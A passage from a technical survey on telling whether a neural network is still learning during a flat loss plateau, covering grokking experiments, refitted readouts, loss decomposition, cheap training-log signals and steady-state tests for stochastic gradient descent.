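Here $\eta$ is the learning rate, $\lambda$ is the weight decay, $U\Sigma Z^\top$ is the singular value decomposition of the negative gradient, and $r$ is the gradient's rank. Leaving out $\Sigma$ discards the gradient's size, so apart from weight decay every step has the same length, however small the gradient.

Anyone who searches a finished run for a flat stretch will probably find one. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan therefore used development runs to fix their settings and their window, updates 4,500 to 12,000, before drawing the initial weights and data splits for 20 new runs. Throughout the window, all 20 runs classified every training pair correctly, and each run's training loss varied by 6.3% to 7.8%. The loss stayed near 1.5, which corresponds to a typical probability of about 23% for the correct answer, compared with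 3% for guessing.

| Measure, range over 20 runs | Start of window | End of window |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on training pairs | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy on held-out pairs | 0% | 91.7–98.4% |
| Fourier fraction | 0.018–0.020 | 0.115–0.116 |
| Typical size of training logits | 0.72–0.74 | 0.46–0.48 |
| Norm of hidden weights | 129–131 | 57–58 |

The Fourier fraction measures how far the hidden neurons respond to the sum of the two numbers rather than to the numbers separately. Let $H$ hold the hidden activations, with one row for each of the 961 pairs. The fraction is

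$$A_H = \frac{\lVert P_{\text{add}}H\rVert^2}{\lVert CH\rVert^2},$$

where $C$ subtracts each neuron's mean, and $P_{\text{add}}$ also averages over all pairs with the same sum. It is 1 if every neuron's response depends only on the sum, and a random pattern of responses would score about 0.03. Most of the rise to 0.12 came from clearing away other activity. The part of the activations that depends on the sum grew by 22% to 31%, while the total variation fell by about 80%.

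The logits shrank by about a third over the same window. On training pairs that are all correct, shrinking alone would have raised the loss, so improvements in the pattern of the logits must have offset the increase. This is the opposite of the logit growth described in the previous section.

The loss fell by 1.5% to 3.4% as held-out accuracy rose from 10% to 90%. Kumar and Sankaranarayanan then preregistered a stricter test on sums modulo 23, which required accuracy to reach 90% with almost no fall in the loss. Only 10 of 20 runs passed, short of the required 18, so the claim of a full recovery with no fall in the loss failed its test. All 20 runs passed a second preregistered test, which required only 50% accuracy.

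### Refitting the readout

To find out when the representation became good enough, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan froze the network at regular checkpoints and fitted a new readout to its hidden activations. The fit is ridge regression, which is least squares with a penalty on large coefficients:

$$\hat B = \arg\min_B\; \lVert H_S B - T_S\rVert^2 + \tau\lVert B\rVert^2.$$

$H_S$ contains the activations on the training pairs, $T_S$ contains the correct answers, and $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty. The new readout is never used in the network, so fitting it doesn't affect the training run. It is fitted only on the training pairs, and its score on the held-out pairs measures how well the representation supports generalization.

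In all 20 runs, the refitted readout first reached 90% accuracy at update 6,500. The network's own readout reached it more than 3,000 updates later, between updates 9,631 and 11,665. At update 6,000, the refitted readout was above 70%, while the network's own had not passed 5.7%. Stopping training then would have left a nearly useless classifier, even though refitting its readout would have been enough to classify most examples correctly.

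Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, looked for the same separation in networks that grok modular addition, the composition of permutations, and parity (whether a hidden subset of the input has an even or odd number of minus signs). They measured how many random dimensions a representation needs for flat boundaries to separate its classes. This number fell steadily throughout training. Depending on the task and architecture, 5% to 50% of the total fall on test inputs came before test accuracy began to rise.

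Chou and colleagues also found a case that only looked like delayed learning. In a published example of grokking on handwritten digits, test accuracy rose late, to about 80%, but a refitted readout got worse during the plateau. The training setup had multiplied the initial weights by more than four and used 1,000 of the 60,000 training images. When they removed both of these unusual choices, the delay disappeared. The gap between a refitted readout and the network's own is therefore ambiguous at a single checkpoint, and how it changes over several checkpoints is more informative.

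A refit can also miss progress, so a flat refit is weaker evidence than a rising one. When Kumar and Sankaranarayanan trained a one-block transformer on sums modulo 113, the refit reached 50% a median of 1,200 updates after the network did. Ridge regression gave equal weight to all 56 frequencies in which the answer can be written, but only 7 to 13 of them carried a signal. After they restricted the refit to the 8 strongest frequencies in the training data, it reached 50% a median of 700 updates before the network.

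### How special the case is

Kumar and Sankaranarayanan found no suitable training settings in a first search of 96 runs. In a second search, of 48 runs, they selected the settings partly by held-out accuracy. Their experiment therefore shows that a network can learn while its loss is almost flat, but not that this is common.

The update rule matters too. Under ordinary gradient descent, steps shrink with the gradient, whereas here they stay the same length. Fixed-length steps alone are not enough to keep the loss flat. In deeper networks, Kumar and Sankaranarayanan replaced the special rule with the plain gradient scaled to a fixed length, and the networks still generalized, but their loss fell as they did. With the original rule, networks of three to five hidden layers met a similar criterion in 117 of 120 runs, but none met it when the modulus was changed to 23 or the width was doubled.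 The transformer also needed a slowly decaying multiplier on its logits. Without it, the training loss fell by 7% to 10% as held-out accuracy rose.

They also proved two theorems for one-hidden-layer networks. In the first, training loss stays within 0.0201 of its value for uniform guessing while held-out accuracy rises from 0% to 100%. In the second, the loss stays within 5% of a chosen level, which can be arbitrarily low, and the refit generalizes before the network does. Both theorems start from specially constructed weights, and the first needs at least 515,302 hidden neurons for sums modulo 101. No one has proved that training from ordinary random weights ever reaches these starting points.

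### Progress measures from a finished mechanism

A refit requires no knowledge of how the network solves its task. Earlier work on grokking started from exactly that knowledge. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113 and worked out its algorithm from the final weights. The network represents each number as an angle, adds the angles, and gives each possible answer $c$ a logit close to

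$$\sum_k \alpha_k \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi k\,(a+b-c)}{113}\right),$$

with only five values of $k$. At the correct answer all five waves peak together, while elsewhere they largely cancel.

Nanda and colleagues then computed two measures on the earlier checkpoints. For the restricted loss, they wrote the logits as a sum of waves and computed the loss using only the constant term and the waves at the five key frequencies. This loss falls once the general algorithm starts to work. For the excluded loss, they removed the key frequencies and computed the loss on the training data. This loss rises once the network depends on the algorithm, because removing those frequencies should not affect memorized answers.

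The network memorized its training data in the first 1,400 epochs. From then until epoch 9,400 the training and test losses stayed flat, but the excluded loss rose and the restricted loss began to fall. The test loss dropped only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, as weight decay removed what remained of the memorized solution. The person in the first section who tested a grokking network halfway along its plateau would have seen from the excluded and restricted losses that it was still learning.

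But that person could not have computed them at the time, because the five frequencies come from the finished network. Barez and colleagues note that researchers typically derive progress measures from a finished network and then apply them to earlier checkpoints. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that their measures took much manual work, apply to one task, and cannot predict when the jump will come. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) extended both measures to other group operations, such as composing permutations, so they now cover more than one task, but they still require a known algorithm.

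### Splitting the loss by example and direction

One can also search for hidden changes without knowing the algorithm. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that sudden improvements happen throughout training, but at different times for different skills, so that their sum looks smooth. Their method, POLCA, splits the loss of each example $x$ into contributions from separate directions $b$ in weight space:

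$$L(x;\theta_{t+1})-L(x;\theta_t)\;\approx\;\sum_b \langle b,\nabla L(x;\theta_t)\rangle\,\langle b,\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t\rangle + \text{a curvature term}.$$

Each product multiplies how sensitive the example is to movement along $b$ by how far the weights moved in that direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues choose the directions in which the loss curves most sharply at successive checkpoints. They add up each example's contributions over time and group the examples whose resulting curves have similar shapes.

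The first test of POLCA used a transformer with 9 million weights that adds three-digit numbers. Its overall loss levels off around step 1,000. Grouping the answer digits by their ordinary loss curves produced no groups whose sharpest change came after that point, while 35.5% of the groups found with POLCA had theirs after it. POLCA also isolated the skill of carrying a one. In its purest group, 97% of the digits involved a carry, compared with 51% in the purest group from ordinary loss curves. That 51% is close to chance, since two random digits produce a carry 45% of the time.

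They then trained a model with 40 million weights on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one group that a simple grammatical label could describe. Along one direction, the loss on noun phrases that rename the noun before them moved opposite to the loss on similar phrases, such as items in a list. The same kind of cancellation as in the arithmetic-and-prose example therefore occurs in real text, although the decreases were generally larger than the increases.

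The 35.5% figure calls for some caution because Kangaslahti and colleagues date a breakthrough to the moment when a curve bends most, and every curve has such a moment, even one that contains only noise. The match with carrying is better evidence that POLCA finds real skills. The method also takes a lot of compute and storage, because it needs curvature estimates and very frequent checkpoints (every 20 steps in the addition experiment). This makes splitting the loss by direction impractical for most runs, though splitting it by example is still feasible.

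### Features that form before the loss falls

Another way to detect learning is to probe for intermediate results. In *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks*, Naidu, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on ten tasks, including binary addition, multiplication and graph search. No model saw its training data more than once, so memorization could not explain a delay. In six of the tasks, the best loss for a given amount of compute stayed flat or fell slowly over a long range of compute, then dropped quickly. They trained probes to read the intermediate quantities a textbook algorithm would compute, such as the carry bit in addition. Several became readable during the slow phase, and Naidu and colleagues call these quiet features.

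Readable information may be useless to the network, so they also erased it. If a probe has weights $w$ and bias $b$, replacing the activations $x$ with

$$x^* = x - \frac{w^\top x+b}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w$$

leaves the probe exactly undecided while changing $x$ as little as possible.

| Task | Erased feature | Loss before | Loss after | After erasing a random direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit addition | carry | 0.00000000075 | 0.031 | 0.00000000078 |
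| 16-bit addition | next bit of first number | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000075 | 0.00000000085 |
| 32-bit addition | next bit of first number | 0.00000000015 | 0.79 | 0.000035 |
| Breadth-first graph search | queue of nodes to visit | 0.0011 | 0.13 | 0.0046 |

The carry and the queue clearly matter. The next bit of the first number mattered a great deal in 32-bit addition but not at all in 16-bit addition, so a probe's success alone is poor evidence that the network uses a feature. Judging by the very low starting losses, Naidu and colleagues erased features from models that had already mastered addition, so their results are only indirect evidence about features on the plateau. Many quiet features faded again in the runs with the most compute, perhaps because those models learned another representation.

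Naidu and colleagues suggest that the loss stays flat because the tasks are all-or-nothing, so getting a few carries right still leaves the answer wrong. But checking each part of the output separately can reveal partial success. In *What Happens During the Loss Plateau?*, Gopalani and Hu (2025) trained a small transformer to copy the first number of a sequence and then add each neighbouring pair modulo 17. During the plateau, it copied the first number correctly and failed on most of the rest. In multi-digit addition, the part solved during the plateau was the leading digit.

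During the plateau, the share of attention on the positions that matter rose gradually. To test whether attention was limiting learning, Gopalani and Hu multiplied the attention at those positions by 10, and the network learned sooner. Multiplying by 0.2 or 0.5 prolonged the plateau. Starting with the final attention weights removed the plateau, while starting with the final weights of the other layers did not. This is strong evidence, at least for this task, that slow progress inside the attention layer determined how long the plateau lasted.

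The refit test gives a similar result for networks that learn numerical functions. In *Awakening of the Buddha*, Kumar (2026) trained networks to imitate a target function that depends on only a few directions of the input. For one target, the error of a refitted readout fell from 0.829 to 0.455 in the first 200 updates, averaged over 50 initializations, while the network's own loss stayed near 1. In related experiments with fixed-length updates, *Can Representation Learning Decouple from Loss Minimization?* (2026) reports plateau losses about 5 to 11 times higher than the loss achievable with the learned directions.

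### What to check before calling a plateau the end

Breaking the loss down by groups of examples and refitting a readout on frozen activations are both useful checks before concluding that a plateau is the end of learning. Both need several checkpoints from the plateau, because how the results change across checkpoints matters more than their values at any one checkpoint.

The groups should be based on skills, not only on sources. For example, "arithmetic with a carry" is a better group than "text from mathematics websites". When answers are several tokens long, each token position can be its own group. Each group needs its own noise floor because smaller groups are noisier. With many groups, a few will cross their thresholds by chance, but a second set of examples from the same group can confirm an apparent change.

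The refit must train and test the readout on separate examples, and both sets must stay the same at every checkpoint. Rescaling the activations to a common size also helps. Otherwise the ridge penalty becomes stronger as activations shrink, and the refit may change merely because of their scale. Refitting a readout over a language model's entire vocabulary takes a lot of compute, but refitting one that chooses among a few answers to one kind of question takes little.

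| Refit over the plateau | Network's own accuracy | Likely meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Rising | Flat | The representation is improving and the readout lags behind |
| Flat, well above the network | Flat | The readout makes poor use of a settled representation |
| Falling | Flat or rising | The representation is getting worse for this task |
| Flat, near the network | Flat | A linear readout finds no progress in the last layer |

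Only the last row supports stopping, and only if the group losses are also flat. Even then, a refit at the last layer can miss progress in earlier layers, or progress in a form that ridge regression handles badly. Probes for intermediate results at several layers can detect some of what the refit misses.

### Toy tasks and early plateaus

Much of this evidence comes from early in training, before anyone would consider stopping. The networks of Kumar and of Gopalani and Hu had not yet learned their tasks. Gopalani and Hu also examined real language models, but only early in training. In OLMo-2 7B, the cosine similarity between activations at different positions fell from 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. Such early changes have little bearing on a plateau after hundreds of thousands of steps.

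The plateaus in modular addition come after the network has fitted its training data, so hidden learning isn't confined to the early phase. But those networks are trained repeatedly on a few hundred or a few thousand examples, and a large gap between training and test accuracy is a sign that something is left to learn. There is no such sign when a language model is trained on most of its text only once. Naidu and colleagues come closer to that situation by training in a single pass over the data, though on tasks with exact rules.

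Natural text probably produces fewer long plateaus than these tasks do, because a model can improve at one thing while it is stuck on another. But the loss averages over all of these skills, which makes any single improvement harder to see. The Wikipedia experiment supports this second point, though its model is tiny by current standards. None of these studies follows a large language model through the last part of its run, so we can't learn from them how often a model is still learning during a late plateau. Evidence from larger models comes mostly from crosscoders, which a later section covers. Computing group losses on saved checkpoints requires no further training, so it makes sense to check them even if hidden learning turns out to be rare.

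## Signals to log at every step

Group losses and refitted readouts take too much compute to measure throughout a long run. Four signals that need less compute can help decide when to measure them: the size of the weight update, the change in each layer's weight norm, the fraction of neurons that switch on or off on the reference inputs, and the cosine similarity between successive activations.

Updates and norms can be computed from the weights alone. A norm takes about two arithmetic operations per weight, while a training step takes about six per weight for every token in the batch, so the extra compute is negligible. Counting switched neurons or comparing activations requires running the network on the reference inputs, which takes about a third as much compute per token as training. With a reference set one fifth the size of a training batch, this increases the run's total compute by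 about 7% if done at every step, or 0.13% if done every 50 steps.

### The size of the weight update

*Weight Decay may matter more than muP for Learning Rate Transfer* (2025) recommends the relative update, $\lVert\Delta W\rVert/\lVert W\rVert$, where $W$ holds one layer's weights and $\Delta W$ is the change in them. Dividing by the norm matters because an absolute change of 0.1 is large for a layer whose norm is 1 but tiny for one whose norm is 100.

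The relative update is a poor stopping signal because it need not shrink when learning ends. Updates increase the norm of the weights until weight decay balances the growth. For AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay, the relative update then often settles near $\sqrt{2\eta\lambda}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ the weight decay. *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) gives a value of 0.022 for $\eta=0.0024$ and $\lambda=0.1$. At that value, the weights turn by about 1.3 degrees per step, whether or not the network is still learning.

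A learning-rate schedule causes a different problem. Defazio (2025), in *Why Gradients Rapidly Increase Near the End of Training*, showed that gradient descent with weight decay pushes each normalized layer (one whose output the network rescales to a standard size) toward the ratio

$$\frac{\lVert g\rVert}{\lVert W\rVert} = \sqrt{\frac{2\lambda}{\eta_t}},$$

where $g$ is the layer's gradient. If the learning rate falls to a quarter, this target doubles. The relative update is $\eta_t$ times the ratio, so its target halves. One curve suggests that something new is happening and the other that training is winding down, but both follow from the schedule.

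In a language model with 120 million weights, the gradient norm more than doubled toward the end of training. When Defazio lowered the weight decay in proportion to the learning rate, most of the rise disappeared. This is good evidence that a late rise in the gradient norm can come from the optimizer's settings rather than from new learning.

### Sudden changes in the weight norm

In *What Can a Time Series of Loss, Weight Norm, or Neuron Activation*, Karlov and Kravatskiy (2026) tested how much a log of one number per step can reveal. They trained an image classifier with about 15,000 weights for 10,000 updates. At update 4,000, they froze layers, permanently set some weights to zero (pruning) or cut the learning rate. The log of the weight norm took up 39 KiB, while a record of all the weights took up 559 MiB.

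They computed several statistics of the norm in overlapping windows of 1,000 updates. An alarm went off when the median over the latest windows differed from the median over the preceding ones by more than a threshold set on separate runs. To count false alarms, they also tested logs from unchanged training, rescaled or smoothed copies of those logs, and logs from training with larger batches.

| Statistic of the weight norm | Strong interventions detected | False alarms | Median delay in updates |
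|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute change per update | 27 of 28 | 0 of 16 | 500 |
| Dimension estimate | 27 of 28 | 0 of 16 | 1,000 |
| Mean absolute change, divided by the standard deviation | 28 of 28 | 0 of 16 | 1,500 |
| Scatter around a fitted line, divided by the mean | 28 of 28 | 10 of 16 | 500 |
| Mean | 4 of 28 | 0 of 16 | 1,000 |

The dimension estimate, the study's main subject, measures roughly how many independent quantities are needed to describe the norm's recent movement. The mean absolute change is much simpler and was the fastest statistic that raised no false alarms. When Karlov and Kravatskiy varied the time of the intervention, the mean absolute change detected all 30 events, again without false alarms. The dimension estimate detected 19 and raised alarms in 5 of 10 unchanged runs.

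These interventions restricted the updates from outside, which is much easier to detect than a network running out of things to learn. Dividing the learning rate by 100 makes every step smaller, so the norm changes less. A planned learning-rate decay could trigger the same alarm. Grokking is a fairer test of hidden learning. Karlov and Kravatskiy report that in only 2 of 6 grokking runs was the dimension estimate higher while validation accuracy rose than both before and after.

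Thresholds may not carry over to another network either. In ResNet-18, a larger image classifier, the rule based on the dimension estimate detected all six freezes but missed pruning and learning-rate cuts. It also raised false alarms when applied to the norms of single layers. Layer norms are still worth logging because they show where a change happened, but each layer probably needs its own threshold.

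Several weight statistics can also be combined to divide a run into a few phases. *Latent State Models of Training Dynamics* (2023) does this by fitting a hidden Markov model to 14 statistics, including norms and singular values. *PolyPythias* (2025) applies the method to language models. Since norms are among the inputs, a new phase may reflect a change of scale rather than a change in what the network computes.

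### Neurons that switch on or off

A ReLU neuron is on for an input if the number that enters its ReLU is positive. The regime change hypothesis of Pérez-Corral and colleagues is that the pattern of on and off neurons tends to settle early, while later training refines the weights within that pattern. To test it, Pérez-Corral and colleagues recorded two quantities after every batch $i$. For a network with $p$ weights, the mean absolute weight change is

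$$\Delta w_i = \frac{1}{p}\,\lVert w_i - w_{i-1}\rVert_1.$$

The fraction of flipped activation bits is

$$\Delta a_i = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\frac{1}{|S|\,n_l}\sum_{x\in S}\lVert \mathrm{act}_l(x;w_i)-\mathrm{act}_l(x;w_{i-1})\rVert_1,$$

where $\mathrm{act}_l(x;w)$ lists a 1 for every neuron in layer $l$ that is on for input $x$ and a 0 for every neuron that is off, $n_l$ is the number of neurons in that layer, and $L$ is the number of layers. The set $S$ contains fixed validation inputs, one fifth as many as a training batch. If a single layer has 250 neurons and $S$ has 20 inputs, there are 5,000 bits, and 50 flips give a value of 1%.

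Both curves were smoothed with a moving average over 30% of an epoch, then rescaled so that each curve's 0.5th percentile became 0 and its 99.5th percentile became 1. The average height of a rescaled curve measures how long the changes stay large compared with that curve's own range. The ratio $\rho$ is the average height of the weight curve divided by that of the flip curve, so it is above 1 if flips die down sooner than weight changes.

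Across 18 pairs of model and dataset, $\rho$ averaged 3.85. The median was about 2.7, and seven pairs were below 2. These six pairs include both extremes:

| Model and dataset | Optimizer | Weight curve | Flip curve | $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network, MNIST | SGD | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| ResNet34, CIFAR-100 | Adam | 0.74 | 0.66 | 1.12 |
| EfficientNet-B0, CIFAR-100 | AdamW | 0.58 | 0.18 | 3.2 |
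| Swin, Food-101 | AdamW | 0.86 | 0.12 | 7.2 |
| ViT-B16, CIFAR-100 | AdamW | 0.87 | 0.08 | 11 |
| GPT-2, WikiText | AdamW | 0.97 | 0.08 | 12 |

The highest ratios are high largely because the weight curves hardly fell. GPT-2's average of 0.97 means its updates stayed near their largest size almost throughout. The runs used no learning-rate schedule, and Adam's steps depend little on the size of the gradient, so little would have made the updates shrink. Lowering the learning rate steadily to zero would have reduced this average to about 0.5. If the flips had stayed the same, $\rho$ would have been about 6 instead of 12.

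Pérez-Corral and colleagues call these quantities proxies for cumulative change rather than stabilization times, so a ratio of 3.85 doesn't mean that the neurons settled 3.85 times earlier. The rescaling also discards the final flip rate. A flip rate that falls from 2% to 1% per step gives the same rescaled curve as one that falls from 2% to zero, if both declines have the same shape. Determining whether flips have stopped therefore requires the raw rate.

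They also proved that for almost every setting of the weights and almost every input, there is some distance $\varepsilon > 0$ such that moving the weights by less than $\varepsilon$ flips no neuron. This is because the number entering each ReLU is almost never exactly zero and varies continuously with the weights, so a small enough change can't alter its sign.

The proposition gives no minimum size for $\varepsilon$. In the two-neuron network of the first section, the first neuron's pre-activation is $2x-1$. At $x=1$ this equals 1, so the bias would have to fall by 1 to switch the neuron off. At $x=0.501$, a fall of 0.002 is enough. The proposition also holds at the start of training, so it doesn't show that late training steps are small enough to leave the pattern unchanged.

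### Flips and learning can come apart

Between flips, a ReLU network computes an affine function, meaning a linear function plus a constant. The weights can still change that function. At $x=1$ both neurons of the two-neuron network are on, and

$$f(x) = 3(2x-1)-(x+4) = 5x-7.$$

Raising the first neuron's outgoing weight from 3 to 6 gives $11x-10$ instead. The output at $x=1$ goes from $-2$ to 1 without any flips.

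In *Bias-Only Training Dynamics in ReLU Networks*, Chaudhari and Moura (2026) studied networks with one hidden layer in which training changes only the neurons' biases. As long as no neuron flips, training is an ordinary least-squares fit with the on-off patterns as its inputs. It can still fit any targets if the patterns of the training examples are linearly independent. They also proved that, over a fixed training time, the fraction of neurons that flip is at most of order $1/\sqrt{m}$ in a layer of $m$ neurons. Making the layer 16 times as wide divides this bound by four, so a low flip rate may only mean that the layer is wide.

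The same thing happens in a full-sized model. *OUI as a Structural Observable* (Fernández-Hernández, Mestre and colleagues, 2026) shows an image transformer whose activation measure levels off long before its training and validation losses stop improving.

Flips can also continue when little is left to learn. Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) analysed a two-neuron classifier of three points in *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*. Its hidden bias fluctuates around zero, which switches both neurons on and off for the middle point, while the boundary between the classes converges. They saw similar late switching in a network with 16 hidden neurons that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 5s. In 7 of 30 runs of that experiment, every hidden neuron ended up permanently off, so the network had failed even though it had no flips and its activations were perfectly steady.

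The reference set should also include some inputs with small margins (those close to the boundary between classes), because typical inputs may lie too far from the boundary to show much of the change that happens late in training. *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why* (Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2024) found that the places in input space where neurons switch can move away from the data and toward this boundary after test accuracy has levelled off. In a ResNet-18, resistance to adversarial examples (inputs with small changes designed to cause errors) began to rise after about 10,000 steps and nearly matched ordinary test accuracy by step 200,000.

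A cheaper activation measure avoids the separate reference inputs. Fernández-Hernández and colleagues' indicator, OUI, uses the training batch. For a layer of $d$ neurons and a batch of $B$ inputs, of which $s_j$ turn neuron $j$ on, it is

$$\mathrm{OUI} = \frac{1}{d}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\frac{\min(s_j,\,B-s_j)}{\lfloor B/2\rfloor}.$$

A neuron that is on for 30 of 100 inputs contributes 0.6 to OUI. If it later responds to a different 30, it still contributes 0.6, so OUI doesn't detect the change. OUI does fall when neurons die, which can look like stability in a flip count. Both measures work best on ReLU networks. Most language models use smooth activation functions with no sharp on-off threshold, and neither measure covers their attention layers.

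### Cosine similarity of activations

Comparing the activations themselves works for any activation function. McEntire (2026), in *Leap+Verify*, did this to decide when one could skip training steps by extrapolating the weights. Every 50 steps, he ran a language model on 100 fixed sentences, joined its final hidden activations into one vector $a_t$, and computed

$$s_t = \frac{a_t\cdot a_{t-50}}{\lVert a_t\rVert\,\lVert a_{t-50}\rVert}.$$

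Two thresholds divided training into "chaotic", "transition" and "stable" regimes. Over 2,000 steps, with five random seeds per model, GPT-2 (124 million weights) was stable at an average of 13.4 of its 40 checkpoints. A Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights was stable at an average of 1.0 and chaotic at 25.6.

The regimes had some predictive value within a model. Extending GPT-2's recent path by five steps in a straight line lowered the validation loss at 24% of stable checkpoints, compared with 9% of transition checkpoints. But for Qwen's transition checkpoints the figure was 37%, higher than for GPT-2's stable ones. McEntire had calibrated the thresholds on GPT-2, and the labels evidently don't mean the same thing in both models.

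The boundary between the chaotic and transition regimes fell within 50 steps of the same point across seeds. All runs followed the same learning-rate schedule, which may partly explain the agreement. A lower learning rate makes successive activations more alike, even if the network still has much to learn.

Slow drift can also go unnoticed when each similarity is high. A value of 0.999 corresponds to a turn of about 2.6 degrees. If every turn went in the same direction, the similarity to the starting vector would fall to zero after 35 turns, or 1,750 steps. A few large activations can also dominate the score. In the Pythia model of the second section, three channels ended up with 99% of the squared length of one token's activations. If those three stayed fixed while all the others changed to unrelated values, that token's similarity would still be 0.99. Standardizing each channel before the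 comparison helps, and a later section covers CKA, a more robust score.

### When to run a costlier check

Neuron flips and activations should trigger most of the checks that take more compute, because they reflect the computation more directly than update sizes and norms do. Each measurement should compare the network with its previous version, to catch sudden changes, and with a fixed checkpoint from further back, to catch slow drift. Neurons that flip back and forth add little to the comparison with the fixed checkpoint.

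| Pattern in the log | Check to run | False alarms to expect |
|---|---|---|
| Flips rise or similarity drops while the loss is flat | Group losses and refitted readouts | A change in learning rate or data mixture, neurons close to their thresholds |
| Flips and activations stop moving further from the fixed checkpoint | Branches to measure the noise floor, then group losses and refitted readouts | A lowered learning rate, dead neurons, very wide layers, a few dominant channels |
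| The mean absolute change of the weight norm falls suddenly | The updates of each layer, in case one has frozen by mistake | A planned cut in the learning rate |
| The gradient norm rises late in the run | None, unless flips, activations or group losses also change | Weight decay combined with a falling learning rate |

False alarms can last a long time after the learning rate changes, because the weight norm approaches its new balance slowly. In the AdamW example above, the time constant is $1/(\eta\lambda)$, or about 4,167 steps. At a tenth of that learning rate, it would be about 42,000 steps, which may be longer than the rest of the run.

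## Testing whether the optimizer has reached a steady state

At a constant learning rate, the loss usually falls for a while and then fluctuates around a level that depends on the learning rate. The run has reached a steady state once its statistics stop drifting. Lowering the learning rate at that point usually lowers the loss again, even though the flat loss curve makes the run look finished.

### Progress, then fluctuation

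The simplest example has a single weight $\theta$ and the loss $f(\theta)=\theta^2/2$. The true gradient is $\theta$, but the optimizer works with $\theta+\xi$, where the noise $\xi$ has mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$ and represents the luck of which examples are in the batch. With a constant learning rate $\eta$, each step gives

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta(\theta_t+\xi_t) = (1-\eta)\,\theta_t - \eta\,\xi_t.$$

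Suppose $\theta$ starts at 10, with $\eta=0.01$ and $\sigma=1$. In the transient phase, the average of $\theta$ over many such runs shrinks by 1% per step. Meanwhile the noise scatters the runs, until each step removes as much scatter as it adds. This happens at the variance

$$v = \frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2-\eta} \approx 0.005,$$

which corresponds to a typical distance of 0.07 from the minimum. The average of $\theta$ falls to that size after about 490 steps, and the stationary phase begins. From then on the average loss stays near 0.0025, however long training continues. A learning rate of 0.001 would bring it down to 0.00025, but the transient would last about 6,100 steps.

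Pesme, Dieuleveut and Flammarion (2020), in *On Convergence-Diagnostic based Step Sizes for Stochastic Gradient Descent*, give the general form for convex losses that curve upward by at least $\mu$ in every direction. If $\theta_*$ is the minimum and the learning rate is small enough, then

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert\theta_n-\theta_*\rVert^2 \le (1-\eta\mu)^n\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2 + \frac{2\eta\sigma^2}{\mu}.$$

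The bound's dependence on the starting distance shrinks exponentially, while the noise term remains. Neural network losses aren't convex, so the bound doesn't guarantee that training a neural network goes through the same two phases.

### A level loss without a zero gradient

A stationary point is a setting of the weights at which the gradient of the full training loss is zero. A stationary distribution, also called an invariant distribution, is a probability distribution over weights such that weights drawn from it still follow it after one more training step. In the example, $\theta=0$ is the stationary point. If the noise is Gaussian, the stationary distribution is a bell curve centered at zero with variance $v$, and $\theta$ keeps changing even after the run reaches this distribution.

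In *Neural Network Weights Do Not Converge to Stationary Points*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that large networks reach a stable loss without reaching a stationary point. They trained ResNet101, an image classifier, on ImageNet photographs and cut the learning rate tenfold every 30 epochs. Between cuts the loss levelled off, but the norm of the full gradient stayed roughly the same. A 300-epoch run with a constant learning rate of 0.01 made no clear progress after about epoch 50, and its gradient norm did not fall either. Transformer-XL, a language model, behaved the same way.

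Sampling error is unlikely to explain why the gradient did not vanish on ImageNet. A gradient norm measured on a small sample is too high, because noise adds to the length of the average gradient. In one ImageNet check, the estimate fell from 2.68 on the smallest sample to 0.70 on about 160,000 images, by which point it had nearly leveled off. The gradient did vanish on CIFAR-10, which is small enough for the network to fit completely.

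Zhang and colleagues also proved, under restrictions on the initial weights, that the average change in loss per step shrinks to zero during stochastic gradient descent with weight decay. The theorem doesn't establish how low the loss will be or whether the network will generalize. A network may have several stationary distributions in different regions of weight space. Chandramoorthy and colleagues suggest that a larger learning rate makes the network move between these regions more often, so a run that has settled at a small learning rate may have visited only one of them.

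The weights can keep moving even without noise. On the loss $\lambda\theta^2/2$, a noiseless step multiplies $\theta$ by $1-\eta\lambda$. If the curvature $\lambda$ is above $2/\eta$, each step overshoots the minimum by more than the last, and the weights diverge. Ahn, Zhang and Sra (2022) proved in *Understanding the Unstable Convergence of Gradient Descent* that, under mild conditions, gradient descent from almost any starting point cannot converge to a stationary point whose largest curvature exceeds $2/\eta$. In a neural network, the loss can flatten out farther from the minimum, so the weights oscillate in a bounded region instead of diverging. During this behavior, called unstable convergence, the loss can still fall in the long run.

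Training can still be making progress when the next step is not expected to lower the loss. Ahn and colleagues trained a small image classifier with stochastic gradient descent and found, in most of their measurements, that the next step would not lower the loss on average. Yet the loss fell over the run as a whole. Stopping when the expected one-step gain reached zero would have ended training far too early.

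### Pflug's test

Pflug proposed a test in 1983 that compares successive gradients. Chee and Toulis (2018), in *Convergence diagnostics for stochastic gradient descent with constant learning rate*, present it as an algorithm:

1. Set a running sum $S$ to zero and choose a number of early steps to ignore.
2. At each step, compute the gradient $g_n$ on a new batch and update the weights.
3. Add the inner product $g_n\cdot g_{n-1}$ to $S$.
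4. After the early steps, report a steady state as soon as $S$ is negative.

During the transient, successive gradients tend to point the same way and their product is positive. At stationarity it is negative on average. In the example with one weight,

$$\mathbb{E}[g_t\,g_{t+1}] = (1-\eta)\,v - \eta\sigma^2 = -\frac{\eta\sigma^2}{2-\eta} \approx -0.005.$$

The first term, about $+0.005$, is positive because $\theta$ barely changes in one step, so the true gradients are still nearly the same. The second, $-0.01$, is negative because the noise pushes $\theta$ away and the next gradient pulls it back. Pesme and colleagues point out that the negative sign therefore comes from the noise, not from the weights bouncing from one side of the minimum to the other.

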